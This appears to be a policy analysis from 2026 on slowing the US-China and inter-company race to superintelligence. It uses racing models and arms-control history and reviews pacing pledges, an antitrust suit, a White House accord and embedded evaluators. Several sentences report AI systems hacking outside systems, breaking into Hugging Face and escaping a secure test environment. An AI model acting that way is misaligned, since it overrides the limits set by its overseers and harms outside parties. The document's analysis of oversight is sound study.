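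The possibility that China's intentions will change is a weaker reason to race than it first appears. China has far less computing power than the United States, so if its intentions changed, it would still need time to build a dangerous capability, and the United States could watch for that. If China's intentions change easily, American behaviour is also more likely to affect them, which increases the risk of provoking China. Intentions can also shift towards restraint. Trump opposed a slowdown in September, but by November he was saying that superintelligence "may be too super".

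### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. They discussed AI guardrails in May but signed nothing, according to Stan. The governments' accounts of that summit also differed on matters other than AI. Liu, in *China and the U.S. agreed to strategic stability in Beijing*, found that Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine, and that both called the result stability but meant different things by it.

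The September summit produced more on paper. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Both governments announced the channel and promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. *China, U.S. agree on constructive strategic stability* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua on the leaders' tea at the White House, emphasised stable relations and economic results. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards on AI at the summit while Trump resisted curbs. Since Beijing had just rejected a slowdown, Xi probably meant rules for keeping AI controllable, not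 a limit on its progress.

The evidence for the November results is mainly what American leaders said afterwards. Trump told reporters that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its short official record, China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Thorbecke's December column *The AI arms race has a new front*.

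| Commitment | Where it appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue (September) | White House fact sheet | Its agenda, beyond "risks and benefits" |
| Incident channel (September) | Announcements by both governments | Which incidents count and what each side must disclose |
| Joint guardrails (November) | Trump's remarks | What the guardrails are |
| Human involvement in military decisions (November) | Bessent's remarks; a more general Chinese phrase about human control | Which decisions it covers and how anyone would check |

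The American and Chinese accounts of November are compatible, but they may describe different promises. Bessent was talking about war, while "always under human control" could apply to every chatbot and factory robot in China and fits what the Party already wants at home.

Bessent's wording also varied within one interview. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first would cover a drone choosing its target, but the second might not. He did not say whether the human must approve an attack or merely supervise the system. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. The understanding may be broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it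 is much vaguer.

It is unclear whether the dialogue has met. The White House promised its next meeting by November, which has now passed. The presidents' talks in Shenzhen fell within the deadline, but talks between leaders are not a working session in which officials compare risks and draft procedures. Bessent listed the military understanding among the trip's major achievements, but AsiaOne's copy of the Reuters report on his interview mentions no session of the dialogue. The leaders plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

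Nothing the two governments have announced would slow AI development. The understanding on military decisions could become a partial agreement, because it would limit one use of AI, but Bessent stressed that it had nothing to do with competition. Analysts cited by CBS News thought the September steps were important because working groups could keep disputes from escalating. The talks also show that both governments can discuss AI risk while restricting each other's technology, which some observers had doubted.

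### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Whether two wary governments can stop racing depends on what each most wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side most wants to race while the other holds back, whereas in a stag hunt each most wants both to hold back. The stag hunt is named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if they cooperate, though any of them can leave to catch a hare alone.

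The table shows how much one government values each result. The numbers are invented, and only one differs between the two games.

| This government's choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 in a stag hunt, 5 in a prisoner's dilemma | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does. Even if the United States were certain that China would hold back, it would race, for a payoff of 5 instead of 4. The two sides can escape only by changing the payoffs, for example with penalties for cheating. In many repeated games of this kind, fear of later retaliation keeps both sides cooperating, but that fails if the winner of the first round becomes too strong to punish.

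In the stag hunt, the right choice depends on how much a country trusts its rival to hold back. If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a stag hunt with a much lower threshold, because they assume that a lone racer gains very little.

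A false belief about a rival can therefore cause a race. Suppose Washington would prefer mutual restraint but thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing will race no matter what. Even if Washington is sure that Beijing would otherwise hold back, *p* is only 60%, so Washington races. If better evidence cut its estimate to 20%, *p* would rise to 80% and restraint would be the better choice, even if neither country's aims had changed. This is why it matters whether Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, and why dialogue could be useful even if it never produced a treaty.

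Whether the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt depends largely on what they expect superintelligence to do. Rendall and colleagues say a key issue is whether the winner could turn a technological lead into a decisive advantage, citing a 2025 RAND paper by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. If the first builder would control the system and dominate everyone else, racing alone could be worth more than mutual restraint. If the builder would probably lose control, racing alone would be worth much less, and the game would become a stag hunt.

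China's public behaviour fits a stag hunt better than a prisoner's dilemma. Its officials worry about control, the Party's leading journal has published a warning about human extinction, and China has not rushed to buy the best chips on offer. Beijing may also not value superintelligence very highly and may be developing AI at the speed it prefers. In that case, China is not yet racing the United States to superintelligence, though the United States could cause it to start.

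The American evidence is more mixed. Trump has said that beating China matters most and that winning would itself help with the risks, as one would expect from a government in a prisoner's dilemma. His interest in joint guardrails and his approval of chip exports fit that model less well. Leaders also have reasons to sound more determined to win than they are, especially before a negotiation.

The two governments may want different things. If Beijing prefers mutual restraint but Washington would rather race while China holds back, Washington will race whatever Beijing does, and Beijing's best response will be to race too. Chinese reassurance could not prevent this, because Washington would be racing out of a desire to win, not distrust. Washington would hold back only if it came to believe that winning was worth less than it had thought, most plausibly because it doubted that anyone could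 control what the winner built.

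## Whether competing companies can slow down together

Companies train the most capable AI models, so they could slow the race even if neither government asked them to. In September 2026, leaders of the four biggest AI companies said within nine hours of each other that development should be slower. Eleven weeks later, one of those companies, Anthropic, postponed training its next model. Game theory helps explain why companies may keep hurrying even if their leaders sincerely want to slow down, and when one company's restraint can change what the others do.

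### Trading safety for speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

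A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The number *μ* represents how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When *μ* is large, the most capable team usually wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety. When it is small, a slightly less careful team can overtake all the others.

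Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se* to it. But it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so every team settles at

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

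or at total safety if this comes to more than 1.

For example, if *μ* and *e* are both 0.5, two teams would each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the race would end in disaster half the time. Five teams would each choose 0.2, and the chance of disaster would be 80%. If the enmity between two teams rose to 1, they would each choose 0.25.

According to the formula, teams take partial precautions over a wide range of *μ*. They take every precaution once *μ* reaches *en*, and drop all precautions only as *μ* approaches zero, when skill hardly matters. But the race in this model always ends with one team building the AI, and *s* only determines the probability that it goes well, so partial safety is not an intermediate outcome.

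Information makes things worse. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *e* at 0.5 and gives the chance of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams, *μ* = 0.5 | Five teams, *μ* = 0.5 | Two teams, *μ* = 2 | Five teams, *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 78% | 86% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

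A team that knows it is behind takes risks to catch up. If all the teams can see each other's progress, the leader's safety depends on its lead over the second team, and a close race is very dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues call this knowledge an information hazard, because all the teams would be safer if none knew where they stood.

### What restraint is worth

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman suggest that teams could agree to be safer than competition would make them, but they don't calculate how much the teams would gain. In the two-team example where nobody knows anyone's capability, each team's expected payoff from racing is 0.375. If both adopted total safety, it would be 0.75.

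Even a small gain from cheating can destroy that agreement. A team would gain most by cutting its safety to about 0.91, which would raise its expected payoff only slightly, to 0.77. But if each team kept responding to the other's cuts with its own, both would end up back at a safety level of 0.5, with half the expected payoff they had under the agreement.

In the same example, one team can reduce the risk by acting alone. Suppose it binds itself to total safety and its rival knows this. Losing to a careful winner isn't so bad, so the rival also becomes careful and chooses a safety level of about 0.91. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to about 6%. The first team wins only a third of the time, but its expected payoff rises from 0.375 to 0.64. Its promise has to be binding because, once the rival had become careful, the first team would do better by cutting its own safety.

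If only one of five teams is careful, the chance of disaster falls only from 80% to 75%. The careful team has no chance of winning, and the other four race each other at a safety level of 0.25. How much one company's restraint helps therefore depends heavily on how many others are close enough to win. In 2026, at least four American companies are serious competitors, and the Chinese companies are a few months behind them.

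### When it is safer for rivals to know more

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck. Two states compete, and a state with performance *kᵢ* beats one with performance *kⱼ* with probability

*e*^(*mkᵢ*) / (*e*^(*mkᵢ*) + *e*^(*mkⱼ*)),

where *e* is now the base of natural logarithms and *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 the race is a coin toss. At *m* = 6, a state that is ahead by 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and one that is ahead by 0.5 wins about 95% of the time. As *m* grows without limit, the better performer becomes certain to win, as in the earlier model.

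This changes the result about information. States that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, but states that learn they are close take more safety risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races. In their high-enmity example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer when *m* is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6. Complete ignorance is still at least as safe as knowing only one's own capability.

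They illustrate both effects with the early Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviets had 4, so better information might have prevented much of the build-up. But when the Soviets publicly launched the satellite Sputnik, Washington learned that the two countries were close in space technology, and the race sped up. These examples show how the effects could work, but they are too few and too carefully chosen to test the theory.

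AI companies are closely matched and expect rapid progress, which Emery-Xu and colleagues associate with a belief that the race is decisive. Publishing information about capabilities, such as the loss curves from OpenAI and Anthropic, might therefore make them hurry. In both formal models, the information that can do harm is about capability. Evidence that a rival is taking precautions, by contrast, makes an agreement easier to trust.

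The danger also grows if the losing side can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that each state then takes fewer precautions, because a careless rival can undo their benefit. This version of the race fits AI companies better than one in which only the winner can cause a disaster, since a company's systems can do damage before it wins. The OpenAI systems that broke into Hugging Face included a research prototype that the company said it had never intended to release.

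People in experiments also take risks when they fear falling behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. The unsafe choice gave faster progress and more immediate reward, but it raised the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. Early momentum, the other player's behaviour and fear of falling behind could all lead to unsafe choices, so participants' taste for risk didn't fully explain them. The setting was artificial, and unsafe choices endangered only the player who made them, whereas a company that loses control of its AI may harm everyone.

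Restraint also depends on how hostile the rivals are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that if rivals are only moderately adversarial, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. AI companies often dislike each other, but few of their leaders would say a rival's success was as bad as a catastrophe. That should make restraint easier for them than for hostile states.

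### From a petition to an endorsement

The year's first joint effort by people across the industry was *Pacing the Frontier*, a cautious statement that employees released in July. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it had more than 1,200 signatures by the day after its release. Amodei, Pachocki of OpenAI, and the chief scientist of Meta all signed. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing down later, but it did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

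The signatories wanted an outside party that could check whether everyone was slowing down and hold each company to the same rules. In the 2013 model's terms, they were asking for a way to make safety promises binding.

In September the companies' leaders went further. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei published his first essay on pacing on the morning of September 12. Within three hours, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI and had stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right", and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

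The hard part was agreeing on what "slow" meant, and Berkowitz pointed out that the companies had not yet done so. They also had reasons besides safety for making the announcement. Congressional elections were 51 days away, legislators were demanding action on AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing for a pause and a ban on the most advanced systems. By endorsing a milder slowdown, the companies might avoid those measures.

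A company gives up almost nothing by endorsing somebody else's essay. Altman also gave up something more substantial when he said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. That decision relieved the company of some pressure from shareholders, but it did not commit OpenAI to training models more slowly.

David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules that would protect the companies from competition.

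### The antitrust dispute

Six days after the endorsements, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the companies that make these chatbots in federal court in California. According to AP's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow down and that customers will get less for their subscriptions as a result. They want to represent paying subscribers across the United States.

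The plaintiffs' evidence for an agreement is mostly the statements made on September 12. According to Huamani (2026), *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, they also cite the July petition as a sign that coordination had begun earlier. American antitrust law generally lets a company decide on its own to produce less, but forbids it to agree with competitors to do so. The companies could answer that four people publicly agreeing with an essay is not a deal, especially since none of them specified how much they would slow down.

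That defence weakens as pacing becomes more serious. A promise with a date, a speed limit and a penalty for breaking it would reassure rivals, but it would also look much more like an agreement to restrict output. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman recommend cooperating more closely and encouraging groups to merge so that there are fewer teams, but antitrust law was designed to make competitors wary of both.

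Amodei had expected this difficulty. He said the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", but he did not think it had to join the companies' discussions. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. The two positions are compatible if companies begin with steps each can take alone and seek legal protection for anything they do jointly.

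Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The administration's term "moat-digging" means that established companies are protecting themselves from competitors. This criticism is stronger against a broad exemption than against the narrow waiver Amodei described, since companies that could legally agree on the pace of research might also find ways to keep prices high or newcomers out.

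The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also objects, but unlike Sacks, he thinks the danger is real. He says AI could kill everyone if "private self-serving agreements" among profit-making companies govern its safety. The subscribers accept that the companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption, and they don't object to a company slowing down alone.

Sacks and the subscribers therefore both leave companies free to slow down individually, which the July signatories said competition made very hard. Legislation would avoid this problem because it would bind every company without a private deal. It could still favour large companies, which can afford safety tests more easily than small ones. But Amodei's proposals are not obviously an attempt to escape accountability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him arguing that states should be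 free to pass stronger safety laws than Congress does, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued for harm. A company that only wanted to escape accountability would probably oppose both.

### The White House Accord

The administration responded with voluntary self-regulation. On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

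The Accord asks developers of frontier AI models, meaning the most advanced ones, to set up four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether it hacks other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
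- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them.

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but it creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and compared it to a constitution. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

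None of the four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. A company could follow the Accord fully and still train larger models as quickly as its chips allowed. Better controls might slow it slightly if auditors kept finding problems that took time to fix, but the Accord sets no penalty for continuing development before they are fixed. The companies could use the regular meetings to discuss pacing, but if they reached a deal, the Accord probably would not protect them from antitrust claims because it is not a law.

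On the day of the signing, OpenAI introduced products meant to make its AI more persistent and independent. The New York Times reported the same day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, outside auditors and a board committee could be valuable, because they might have given those warnings more weight.

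The government had already shown that it could delay AI companies. In the summer, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Nolan reports, and OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials became concerned about its capabilities. These restrictions required no agreement between the two competitors. But they limited access to finished models, not research on the next ones, and officials imposed them with few published rules.

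### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei's September plan begins with embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside an AI company with much the same access as its employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) gives six people from METR this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

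OpenAI's announcement came about a month after Anthropic's, which is some evidence for what Amodei calls the Race to the Top. In his second essay he writes that when people accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. But OpenAI's leaders had endorsed his September essay and signed an accord calling for outside evaluation, so Anthropic's example may not have been the main cause.

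Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the "race to the top", and that it encourages others to join both races. He considers the "top" that Anthropic offers woefully inadequate. He also suspects that some job applicants mention a safety practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which could mislead other companies about how much recruits care about it. Amodei acknowledges that leading gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the field.

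Companies are likely to imitate each other more in using evaluators than in delaying models. Working with an evaluator takes staff time and requires a company to give up some privacy, but it may help the company recruit. A delay gives customers a reason to leave for a competitor with a better model, and few customers will reward a company for waiting to train its own.

Evaluators could make it safer for rival companies to slow AI development, though they do not slow it by themselves. A company that promises to delay a training run could have METR confirm the delay without telling competitors how capable its unreleased models are. Competitors would get the kind of information that is useful in the formal models, while much of the dangerous kind would be withheld. This would work only if the agreements let evaluators examine research plans and computing use as well as finished models.

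### Anthropic's steps in November

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision. Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that the company is also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to safety projects.

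Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the essay also announced a pause in the general release of new frontier models. Anthropic's experimental 14-day waiting period will apply to each new model that advances the frontier.

| Step | What it restricts | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of at least six weeks | The start of the next generation | Improvements to existing models |
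| Pause in general release | Sales of new frontier models | Sales of current models and research inside the company |
| 14-day wait | Capabilities research with the newest model | The same research with older models |
| Transfer of over 100 staff | Work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference | The work of those who remain in these teams |

The delay and the waiting period directly slow development. The pause in releases costs Anthropic revenue, but it could increase the gap between what the company has and what the public can see. Moving staff should speed up safety work, but it will slow capabilities research less if AI agents can take over much of those employees' work.

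Amodei wants legislation to go much further. He thinks a qualified agency should be able to extend his proposed 60- to 90-day waiting period substantially. He wants government agencies, or organisations they license, to test models before release. Ortutay reports that he would also block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety.

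The two waiting periods roughly indicate how much competition matters to Anthropic. It is willing to wait 14 days alone, but supports a rule that would make it and its competitors wait four to six times as long. The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic describes its own wait as a first small step and may extend it. Still, one would expect this difference from a company that prefers mutual restraint but fears falling behind.

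### Too little, or too soon to tell

Häggström, who thinks the only safe choice is to stop, has calculated how much delay the 14-day wait might add. He makes two assumptions, which he considers generous: that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it, and that nothing useful happens during each wait. The total delay is 6 × 14 = 84 days, or less than three months. The AI Futures Project, which allows for research with older models, expects an even shorter delay.

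In *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Constantin (2026) reports that Amodei defends the pretraining delay by calling six weeks "very substantial". Six weeks is substantial compared with the lead that the best public closed models have over China's best open-weight model. It is about half of that lead, and a company that gave up this much would notice the loss. But the delay is far shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants, and other research can continue in the meantime.

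Technology companies often miss their own deadlines, so outsiders also can't easily confirm that Anthropic would otherwise have begun in November. The announcement came 11 days after the company's stock market debut, when investors had just bought $81 billion of its shares. That timing makes the delay look more like a real sacrifice, though a reputation for caution may also be good for business. METR's staff may be able to say whether the schedule changed.

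Häggström also objects that Amodei makes the longer wait conditional on rules for competitors. He thinks a company on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay or avoid doing so, whatever others do. He supports a policy called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA). The writer Scott Alexander has argued against it, while Mowshowitz and the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin have defended it.

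The racing model supports this moral principle only in part. If only two companies could build superintelligence and one stopped, the other would have nobody left to race and could take its time. With five, four would still be racing, and the chance of disaster would hardly change. The case for stopping alone therefore depends mainly on the second half of the slogan. A leading company that closed its most valuable project out of fear might persuade governments to act when essays had not. But it might also lose its influence, and nobody can say in advance which effect would be larger.

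Amodei replies to such critics that Anthropic would stop if it believed it could not build AI safely, but for now he thinks it can. His disagreement with Häggström is therefore partly about ethics, but mostly about how likely careful development is to succeed.

### What the other companies did

Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*, asks whether anyone else will follow. OpenAI has interrupted its work for safety reasons at least twice. Fortune reported on September 26 that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time after its agents again escaped a secure test environment. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also shut down the research prototype involved and restricted access to it. These steps show that a company can quickly stop part of its work when something goes wrong. But a pause to repair a security failure ends when the repair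 is done, while pacing is meant to slow development even when nothing has failed.

Otherwise, the race looked much the same after September 12 as before. In November, OpenAI released a new flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google DeepMind's chief credited AI with part of the lab's recent gains. This gives no reason to think that the companies slowed down, though they might have moved even faster without the endorsements.

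Anthropic's pretraining delay is the clearest case of a company slowing part of its development without an accident forcing it to. Most of the other measures so far either made it easier to check what companies do or showed that their leaders would accept limits if everyone faced them. That willingness is evidence against the claim that competitors will always prefer to race. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI or Google also adopted a waiting period, since a single company's delay mostly gives its rivals time to catch up.

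## What past arms agreements show about partial limits

The AI companies' attempts at restraint are a few months old at most, so they are little evidence of how long restraint can last. Governments have a much longer record. Since the 1920s, rival powers have repeatedly agreed to limit some weapons while competing in others, sometimes when relations were very bad. The table covers five well-known cases, with separate rows for the two agreements that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in May 1972.

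| Agreement | In force | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | 1923 to 1936 | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| SALT I, on missile launchers | 1972 to 1977, then informally until 1986 | The United States stopped observing the limits |
| ABM Treaty, on missile defences | 1972 to 2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Since 1970 | Survives, though North Korea left in 2003 |
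| Biological Weapons Convention | Since 1975 | Survives, though the Soviet Union secretly broke it |
| New START, on strategic warheads | 2011 to 2026 | Expired without a replacement |

Rivals can therefore sometimes reach partial agreements. The agreements that ended had lasted between 13 and 30 years, counting the time when both superpowers kept to SALT I informally. That is far longer than the extra year or two Amodei wants, but a limit can last for decades without restraining the competition much.

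### From battleships to cruisers and carriers

After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan began building large fleets that they could hardly afford. In February 1922 they signed a treaty with France and Italy that capped the total tonnage of each country's capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The treaty, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Michael Krepon writes in Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) that the Americans gave up 771,000 tons of capital ships, the British 591,000 and the Japanese 415,000.

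The treaty limited the size of other warships to 10,000 tons but not their number. Krepon argues that it therefore "re-channeled" the competition into heavy cruisers and submarines. Aircraft carriers had a tonnage cap, but it was far above what any navy owned. Somogyi and Blanton (2022) explain in *The Washington Naval Treaty* that navies had good reason to build carriers because they had nearly used up their battleship allowance and had hardly touched their carrier allowance. They could also convert unfinished capital ships, as Japan did with the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*, which later took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor. The cap on battleships, the most powerful ships of 1922, thus hastened the development of the carriers that would replace them.

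A conference in Geneva failed to close the gap in 1927, but the London treaty of 1930 limited cruisers, destroyers and submarines and extended the halt on most new capital ships through 1936. According to an article by the historian Roger Dingman for the U.S. Naval Institute, Japanese admirals wanted a fleet at least 70% as strong as the American one, but had to accept little more than 60% in heavy cruisers. Prime Minister Hamaguchi argued that Japan could not win an arms race and got the treaty approved. A gunman shot him soon afterwards, and opponents of the treaty gradually took control of the navy.

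By 1934 those opponents were demanding parity, and Japan gave the two years' notice that the treaty required. American and British leaders made little effort to save it, because they were confident of winning any arms race that followed and had come to see spending on warships as a way to revive their economies. Both sides expected to do at least as well without the treaty, and at least one of them was mistaken.

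It is hard to tell how much the treaty itself restrained anyone. Krepon notes that even in 1936 the United States did not plan to reach its permitted strength until 1942, so Congress's reluctance to spend was limiting the US Navy more than the treaty was. According to the U.S. Naval Institute article, historians generally agree that the naval treaties saved money and improved relations but did not end naval rivalry.

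### From launchers to warheads

SALT I froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles, meaning silos and submarine tubes. The Soviet Union kept about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States 1,054. The agreement capped submarine launchers at 950 for the Soviet Union and 710 for the United States. It did not cover bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry.

The United States and the Soviet Union were both learning to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target. During the 1970s the United States refitted 31 submarines, each with 16 tubes, to carry a missile that usually had about ten warheads. The refit added no launchers, but those submarines alone could then deliver nearly 5,000 warheads. The Soviet Union went from roughly 2,500 strategic warheads in 1972 to more than 10,000 in 1990.

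Negotiators had chosen to limit launchers because satellites could count them. The competition then moved to the number of warheads on each missile, which satellite photographs of silos could not show.

The ABM Treaty did better, since neither side built a nationwide defence against ballistic missiles while it lasted. It allowed each side two defence sites with 100 interceptors at each, and the two countries cut this to one site in 1974. But missile defences were expensive, and an attacker could overwhelm them with extra warheads at lower cost, so each side gave up something it had little hope of making work. The United States left in 2002, when it wanted defences against smaller countries such as North Korea.

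### Limits on everyone else

The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows five of its roughly 190 members to have nuclear weapons and forbids the others to acquire any. Inspectors check that the others do not divert material from civilian reactors. In 1963 President Kennedy feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, but today there are nine. Some of this success would have happened without the treaty, because many countries had little use for a bomb or relied on an ally's. Iraq also ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared facilities while it was a member.

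The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the five nuclear powers to negotiate about disarmament but does not limit the size of their arsenals. The world had about 38,000 nuclear warheads when the treaty took effect in 1970 and about 70,000 in 1986. Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, argues that the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their shared dominance, and this treaty fits that description well. The United States and China might likewise want an agreement that keeps dangerous AI out of others' hands. Such an agreement could last a long time, but it would not slow the two countries' own AI development.

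The Biological Weapons Convention is broader, since it forbids every member to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. But it has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and within about two years had set up a supposedly civilian organisation, Biopreparat, to expand its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat and did not admit to the programme until 1992. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who moved to the United States that year, said he had believed the Americans were cheating too. They had given up their offensive programme in 1969, but without inspections they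 had no good way to prove it.

### New START and what followed

New START avoided the main weakness of SALT I by counting warheads. The United States and Russia could each deploy 1,550 strategic warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers, and each could make up to 18 inspections a year. But the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead, however many it carried. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* notes that it also left out shorter-range nuclear weapons and some of the exotic new ones that President Putin had announced. The treaty did not bind China, which had roughly 250 warheads when it took effect and about 600 by 2025.

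The United States and Russia extended New START for five years in 2021, but inspections had stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year after it invaded Ukraine, but promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'best' became the enemy of the good", 2026), Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

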